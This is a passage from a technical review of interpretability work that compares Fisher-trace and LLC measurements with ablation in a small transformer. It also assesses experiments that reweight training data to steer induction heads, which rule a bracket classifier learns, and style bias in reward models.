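Changes in a component's Fisher trace correlate with changes in its own ablation effect. The correlation is 0.51 and is positive for 97% of the components, and the 33-component panel gave nearly the same result on a second set of strings. But changes in the trace correlate just as well with changes in the median ablation effect of the whole model. A rising trace therefore suggests that components in general have started to matter more, but doesn't show much about which component is responsible. The trace is still somewhat specific,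 since for 82% of the components its association with the component's own effect was higher than its typical association with another component's effect.

To find out why the trace changes, the researchers also built hybrid models that combined weights from two checkpoints. They attributed 44% of the change to the parts that process the component's output, 35% to the parts that supply its input and 21% to its own weights. Late in training, when the traces rose, changes in the input typically accounted for the entire rise, and changes in the component's own weights would have lowered its trace. A rising trace is therefore poor evidence that the component itself has learned something.

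The count of constrained directions is more specific to each component. The researchers calculated it from the Fisher eigenvalues at a much lower temperature, where a direction counts as half constrained at a curvature of one millionth in their units. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.47 with ablation outside the circuit, but only 0.09 inside, where it would be most useful. They attribute this to the circuit components coming to matter more by making steep directions steeper, which raises the trace but not the count. This fits the table, where the trace does slightly better inside the circuit than outside. A difference between heads and MLP layers can't explain the gap, because it appears within both groups. But the circuit has only 26 components, and seven heads with a similar role were counted as outside it.

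### A small ablation

The gain Fisher has by far the highest correlations. To calculate it, the researchers multiply a component's output by $1+g$ and measure how the KL divergence curves upwards as $g$ moves away from zero:

$$K(g) \approx \tfrac12 F_{gg}\, g^2$$

Setting $g = -1$ removes the output, which is zero ablation. The gain Fisher is therefore the curvature at the start of a path that ends in zero ablation. If $F_{gg}$ is 0.2, lowering the output by 5% gives a KL divergence of about 0.00025, and removing it would give 0.1 if the parabolic approximation held all the way to $g = -1$. The correlation of 0.97 shows that the approximation usually ranks a component's changes correctly, though it may get their size wrong.

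This result is useful for understanding ablation because it means that most of the damage from complete removal does not come from pushing the network far outside its normal range. It is weaker evidence that loss geometry reveals function. The gain Fisher is part of the local geometry, since scaling the output is the same as moving the output matrix along one direction in weight space, but the experimenter chose that direction because it leads to ablation. After adjustment for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace had almost no correlation with the ablation effect (0.02 for values and 0.07 for changes).

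The gain Fisher, a measure of a component's role, has zero built in as its replacement value, because scaling the component's output moves it towards or away from zero. Ji and colleagues' description of the measure as needing no replacement value is therefore less accurate. Moving the output towards its average would give a different curvature, and the difference between replacing with zero and replacing with the average was large for the layer-0 heads.

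### What the drifting chains measure

The researchers also ran ordinary SGLD on every component to see what it measures when the chains leave the local region. These estimates follow the quartic coefficient and are almost unrelated to the trace. The quartic coefficient changes in much the same way in all components, with a median correlation of 0.93 between pairs, and it has a weak negative correlation with the ablation effect (−0.24 for values). The estimates therefore mostly reflect how the loss grows far from the trained weights, which follows a trend shared across the model.

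The full-model estimate has a simpler explanation. At most checkpoints, the chains damage the predictions so badly that the loss ends up at roughly 9 to 10, close to the 10.8 the model would get by giving every token the same probability. Subtracting the original loss from a nearly constant number gives an estimate that rises whenever the original loss falls. The correlation between the estimate and the negative of the original loss was 0.99, so anyone using the estimate to follow learning would mostly be tracking the original loss with its sign reversed. After step 2,000, when the original loss changes less, a constant damaged loss explains much less of the variation in the estimate.

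### Tracing a weight change to a variable

The patching identity suggests a better way to connect geometry with a computation. An experimenter can take the output change that a weight shift causes, keep only the part in a subspace known to encode a variable, and patch that part into the original network. If the predictions change almost as much as they did under the weight shift, the geometric response depends mainly on that variable.

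Ji and colleagues tried this with eight posterior draws for each of two components. In head 14:1, the three dimensions that distinguish the closing brackets produced 67% of the full KL divergence on synthetic strings, while random subspaces with 94 dimensions produced 3% to 4%. In MLP 11, the same three dimensions produced 9%, about as much as random subspaces with 166 dimensions. On natural text, the three dimensions produced 5% in the head and 0.4% in the MLP layer.

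The result for head 14:1 is the study's clearest link between a weight perturbation and a particular piece of information. It also shows that the two approaches depend on each other, because the researchers needed activations and interventions to find the subspace. The experiment used only eight draws for each component and kind of text, so it is more a demonstration than a survey.

### Groups and pairs

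The eight layer-0 heads are a good test of redundancy. At step 32,000, removing them one at a time lowered the preference for the correct bracket by a total of 0.08, although some removals raised it. Removing all eight together lowered it by 2.80. By the end of training the difference had mostly disappeared: the single removals lowered the preference by a total of 1.33, and the joint removal lowered it by 1.56.

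The LLC estimates hardly reflected this. At step 32,000, the estimate for all eight heads together was 1.80, compared with 1.84 for the sum of the single estimates, a gap smaller than twice its conservative error bound. At the end of training, the joint estimate was 5.8% below the sum. The theory predicts a joint estimate below the sum for parabolic losses, and such a gap indicates that some heads constrain the same predictions. But the gap was larger at the end of training, when the heads were less redundant under ablation.

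When ablation effects are measured by the loss of preference for the correct bracket, changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces across training had a correlation of 0.22 with changes in the summed effects of single ablations, and 0.03 with changes in the effect of the joint ablation. By this measure, the summed traces predict the summed single effects only weakly and the joint effect hardly at all. The correlation with the summed single effects is 0.71 when those effects are measured by KL divergence, but comparing it with the 0.03 would exaggerate the contrast because the two correlations use different measures.

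To look for interactions directly, the researchers scaled the outputs of two components at once by small amounts. They measured the interaction curvature, which is the part of the joint change in the predictions that no combination of the two separate changes could produce. They compared it with the difference between the damage from removing both components and the sum of the damage from removing each one, after subtracting what a simpler model without interactions would give. Over training, the median correlation between the two measures was 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16 on three new batches of strings for 43 pairs from the circuit, and about 0.05 for 43 control pairs.

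The difference between circuit and control pairs is consistent, but the correlation of 0.16 is weak and accounts for under 3% of the variation in the ranks. The pairs are far from independent, since 28 of the 43 consist of two layer-0 heads. However, the median stayed at 0.10 or above when the researchers left out all the pairs containing any one component. Like the gain Fisher, the measurement is a small version of the ablation it is supposed to predict.

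### One task in one model

The study covers one training run and one synthetic task. That is enough to refute some general claims, such as that a component's Fisher trace always identifies its own role rather than a trend in the whole model, or that a component's total curvature ranks it by importance on any text. But a positive result, such as the count of constrained directions working better outside the circuit, could be specific to brackets or to a skill the model has only partly learned.

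Results are likely to differ between tasks and models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares language models of about this size on a task that requires choosing a larger number. In Pythia-1B, removing five heads lowered accuracy by 68.6 percentage points, and every other removal tested lowered it by less than one point. In OLMo 1B, no removal had much effect on accuracy, although one reduced the model's preference for correct answers. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads did more harm than removing the heads that seemed specific to the task.

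The reference circuit is also limited because the researchers used zero ablation both to select its components and to measure their effects. Backups or counterweights could distort both the selection and the measurements. Agreement with ablation shows that a geometric quantity orders components as ablation does, but if the two disagree, the error could be in the ablation.

The number task in Pythia-1B would make a good second test. Almost all of the measured effect comes from five of the model's 128 heads, so a geometric quantity that is specific to a component's role should distinguish them from the rest without relying on a trend shared by the whole model. Training checkpoints are available, and one could check whether the count of constrained directions fails inside this circuit too.

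## Experiments that retrain models on the basis of the measurements

Retraining tests whether the measurements predict how a model will develop, whereas comparing loss geometry with ablation shows whether two measurements of the same trained model agree. If susceptibilities correctly link a kind of text to the heads that handle it, changing the amount of that text in training should change how those heads develop. A sampling error could make two measurements of one model agree, but predictions based on that error would be unlikely to match the direction in which a new model changes when its training data is altered.

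### From a desired change to new training data

Wang and Murfet call this approach patterning. Let $\mu$ be the list of expected excess losses, one for each component, and let $\chi$ be the response matrix, here with a row for each component and a column for each token. Changing the importance of the tokens by a small amount $dh$ shifts the list by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$, apart from a constant factor. To find the data change for a desired shift, Wang and Murfet use the pseudoinverse of the matrix:

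$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

There are far more tokens than components, so many data changes would produce the same shift, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest. Suppose a single component has susceptibilities of −2 and −1 to two tokens, and the target is a shift of −5. Raising the importance of the second token by 5 would produce this shift, but the pseudoinverse gives a smaller change, raising the first by 2 and the second by 1.

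The formula also divides by the singular values, so shifting a model along a weak pattern requires a large change to the data. In the two-layer transformer from the earlier experiments, the first principal component accounts for 95.75% of the variance and the second for 2.24%. Shifting the heads along the second therefore takes a data change about 6.5 times as large as the same shift along the first. Sampling errors in the weak patterns grow by the same factor.

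Retraining starts from random weights, so the experiments also test whether a prediction made from measurements around one trained model holds in a new training run.

### Speeding up and delaying the induction circuit

In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet targeted the second principal component, which separates the induction circuit from the other heads. The formula then reduces to weighting each token by its value on that component, and this value is strongly negative for induction patterns.

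They estimated susceptibilities for enough text to fill about 4,000 training steps, then trained new models on this text for up to about 20,000 steps. They multiplied each token's loss by a weight based on its susceptibility. Tokens with susceptibilities above 0 had a weight of 1, and those below −2 had a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. The weight varied linearly between these two thresholds, so a token at −1 had a weight of 2.5 in the condition where the maximum was 4. For each condition, they trained four models with different seeds and measured how strongly the heads attended to the induction position.

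| Weight on the strongest induction tokens | Result | Variance due to the second component (one seed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no induction heads | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one induction head, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger induction heads | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three heads | 2.16% |

The heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth as large with a weight of 0 as with a weight of 1. Wang and Murfet plot the attention scores without giving a numerical effect size, but the direction of the effect is clear. With a weight of 0, the susceptibilities to word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat, and all three reweighted conditions had a higher loss on the original text than the baseline.

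Wang and Murfet applied only part of the formula for promoting the circuit. The formula also involves lowering the weights of tokens with positive values, such as word endings, but they left these weights at 1. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the tokens with negative values matter for induction.

A much simpler rule can find similar tokens. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method that ignores the loss on any token the model could predict by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same two-token sequence. This rule covered 31.7% of the paper's 41.7 billion training tokens and requires no sampling. Wang and Murfet's susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute used to train the model. Wang and Murfet did not compare the two approaches. If the simple rule worked equally well, their result would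 still show that susceptibilities find the right tokens, but not that susceptibilities are needed to find them.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ran a similar experiment with more controls. They used influence functions restricted to one head's weights:

$$-\nabla_{\text{head}} L(z)^{\top}\, H_{\text{head}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\text{head}} f$$

Here $z$ is a training sample, $f$ measures how well the head performs its function, and $H_{\text{head}}$ approximates the curvature of the loss in the head's weights. Like patterning, the method uses the geometry around a trained model, but it requires no posterior sampling.

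In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, removing the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) delayed or suppressed induction heads, and duplicating those samples made the heads form faster. Removing random samples had a negligible effect, which makes it less likely that Wang and Murfet's result came simply from training on less data. However, the heads in the Pythia models eventually reached similar scores in all conditions, so the selected samples mostly affected when the heads formed. Wang and Murfet may have found a stronger effect because they removed the strongest induction tokens throughout the text.

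Wang and Murfet also changed the training data by hand and measured the result. When they replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, the "spacing fin" on the susceptibility map lost its shape. When they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a similar fin appeared for brackets. The map therefore depends on the training data, though these experiments don't show which heads are responsible.

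### Choosing between two solutions

The second experiment uses the LLC of whole models. Small transformers classify strings of up to 40 brackets as properly nested or not. The training data excludes strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing it on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

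Since the posterior should favour the solution with the lower LLC when both fit equally well, Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. They estimated susceptibilities for 1,024 strings, then compared the averages for three models that had learned nesting with those for three that had learned counting. After reading the most extreme examples, they wrote programs to generate two types of string:

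- "almost nested" strings, which are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end;
- "almost equal" strings, in which the counts differ by two and the running total of opening minus closing brackets is below zero at least as often as above it.

They replaced some of the incorrectly nested training strings with these and trained 100 models on each dataset, using ten seeds and ten orderings of the data.

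| Training data | Predicted effect | Average accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | More counting | 0.004 |
| With almost equal strings | More nesting | 0.497 |

These effects are large and in the predicted directions. All 100 models trained with almost nested strings learned to count. The almost equal strings had a weaker effect, even though Wang and Murfet replaced 67,100 of the original strings in that dataset and only 36,600 in the almost nested dataset. They attribute the difference to almost nested strings being much rarer in the original data.

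The LLC estimates support only half of the explanation. In 15 existing models, the almost nested data raised the LLC of the nesting solutions and hardly changed that of the counting solutions, as intended. The almost equal data was meant to raise the LLC of the counting solutions, but it lowered the LLC of both, and more so for nesting. Nesting still gained an advantage, so the retraining prediction was correct although the predicted mechanism was wrong.

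Wang and Murfet suggest that the data change was too large for a linear approximation to be accurate. But the susceptibility and the change in the LLC estimate can have opposite signs even for a tiny data change. This happens for a single parabola with localization.

The retraining results also have a simpler explanation. In an almost nested string, the running total falls below zero only in the last two brackets, so the count makes the string easy to reject and checking the nesting earlier doesn't help. In an almost equal string, the count is only slightly off, but the running total always falls below zero somewhere, which is a useful cue for a model that checks nesting. Someone could have made both predictions from the strings alone. Susceptibilities helped the researchers find these strings, but the experiment doesn't show that the LLC explains why the strings work.

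### Reducing style bias in reward models

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to much larger models. These were reward models, which score possible responses to a prompt and are used to train chatbots. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, one labelled as better than the other, and often comes to favour long or heavily formatted responses regardless of their content.

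The researchers measured this bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents good and bad responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The good response has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the bad response does in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. A reward model built on Gemma 2 9B preferred the good response in 87.6% of Easy pairs but only 42.4% of Hard pairs.

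In this experiment, the rows of the response matrix are the losses on the three groups of benchmark pairs instead of the excess losses of components. For each of 74,508 training pairs, the researchers estimated how giving it more weight would change each benchmark loss. Their main target was $(2, -1, -2)$, which asks for a higher loss on Easy pairs and a lower loss on Normal and Hard pairs. The training weight for pair $j$ was

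$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

with $\alpha = 250$. They chose the target and $\alpha$ by trying several combinations. About 5.3% of the pairs received a negative weight. For these, they swapped the good and bad responses and used the size of the weight.

They then retrained the 9B model and used the same training weights for three other models, without estimating new susceptibilities. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over five seeds:

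| Model | Gap between Easy and Hard, before → after | Hard | Easy | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 45.2 → 17.0 | +14.2 | −14.0 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44.3 → 10.5 | +16.0 | −17.7 | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.4 → 13.8 | +13.6 | −16.0 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6 → 34.8 | +2.8 | −2.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 |

The gap shrank by 62% to 76% in the Gemma models but by only 12% in Llama. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the gains on Hard pairs were about as large as the losses on Easy ones. The models relied less on style but did not become better at judging content. RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, is a useful check on general accuracy, although the researchers also consulted it when choosing the target.

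The transfer between Gemma models is encouraging because estimates of a training example's influence can be unstable. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) warn in *f-INE* that the same example can look critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. In the Gemma experiments, the same training weights worked across five seeds and three model sizes. The weak result for Llama suggests that these weights still depend partly on the type of model.

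The main side effect was on prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, where the correct response is to answer. Accuracy on Easy pairs of this kind fell by 44.1 points. The researchers traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse response was a short refusal and the better one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average training weight of only 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall to 13.3 points and preserved the gain on Hard pairs. This is good evidence that the training weights can help explain an effect on behaviour.

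A more detailed target, with 15 benchmark losses separated by subject and difficulty, also avoided most of this side effect. It raised overall accuracy on the 9B model by 1.7 points, but the gain on Hard pairs was smaller (10.2 points) and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

### How simpler methods compare

Training pairs whose good response was much longer than the bad one tended to receive lower weights, so the researchers tested a rule that used only the difference in length. In a single run, the rule raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 30.0 points but lowered it by 41.3 points on Easy pairs and 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. They concluded that a simple length rule did much worse than patterning.

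However, the length rule was far more aggressive than patterning, which swapped only 5.3% of the labels. For pairs within one standard deviation of the average length difference, the length rule set the training weight to about $0.97 - 2.47z$, where $z$ is the difference from that average in standard deviations. The weight is negative for any $z$ above 0.39, which means the pair's labels are swapped. At $z = 1$, the weight is −1.5, so the swapped pair counts one and a half times. The researchers acknowledge that a weaker length rule might give a better trade-off, but did not test one.

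They also compared their results with published figures for SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features from a sparse autoencoder without retraining. Its largest gains on Hard pairs were 10.3 points in its main version and 13.2 in a version that chose features using RM-Bench. These figures come from different reward models, so the comparison is approximate. On models based on Llama 3.1 8B, SteerRM gained 9.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the transferred patterning weights.

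A more informative comparison would use gradients alone. The reward model was not trained to minimise the benchmark losses, so their gradients at the trained weights are generally not zero. For small weight changes, the covariance of two losses depends mainly on the product of their gradients. At the settings used ($n\beta = 300$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$), the training loss halves the variance of the draws only in directions where the curvature reaches about 167. If most directions are flatter than this, comparing the gradient of each training pair with those of the benchmark losses might give similar training weights to those from the susceptibilities. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, so it would be useful to know whether the sampling was necessary.

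### From useful data to the function of a component

The experiments included some of the controls one would want:

| Comparison | Induction circuit | Two bracket rules | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified data | Four seeds | 100 models | Five seeds |
| Random training weights of similar size | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Simple selection rule | Not reported | Not reported | Length only, one run |
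| Selection by loss or gradient | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Susceptibilities for a different target | Not reported | The other solution | 15 benchmark losses |

The lack of a random control is probably the least serious gap. Random weights would be unlikely to speed up a circuit's formation in one condition and prevent it in another, or to reduce accuracy on Easy pairs while raising it on Hard ones. The missing comparisons with simple rules and gradients matter more, because those methods might find the same data with much less compute.

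Even with all these controls, successful retraining would not show that the measurement had identified the right component. Only the induction experiment used susceptibilities of individual heads, and it combined the values for all 16 heads into one score per token. If a labelling error had swapped the names of an induction head and a multigram head, every token would still have the same score, so the retrained models would be the same. Induction heads can also form in different places in the retrained models than in the original.

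The attention score used to detect these heads does not prove their function either. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports high induction scores, from 0.869 to 0.978, for all eight small language models it covers. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring head in each model and compared the loss of copying ability with the effect of removing random heads. The difference was clear in some models but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) mentions in its review of earlier work that repeated text may also train heads that oppose copying.

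A more direct test would start from a checkpoint at which the heads already have distinct roles. Researchers could select data using one head's susceptibilities, continue training, and use ablation to check whether that head's contribution changed more than the other heads' contributions. This test may still not separate heads that share a function. In Pythia-14M, Chen and colleagues found that samples selected for one induction head also affected the other induction heads.
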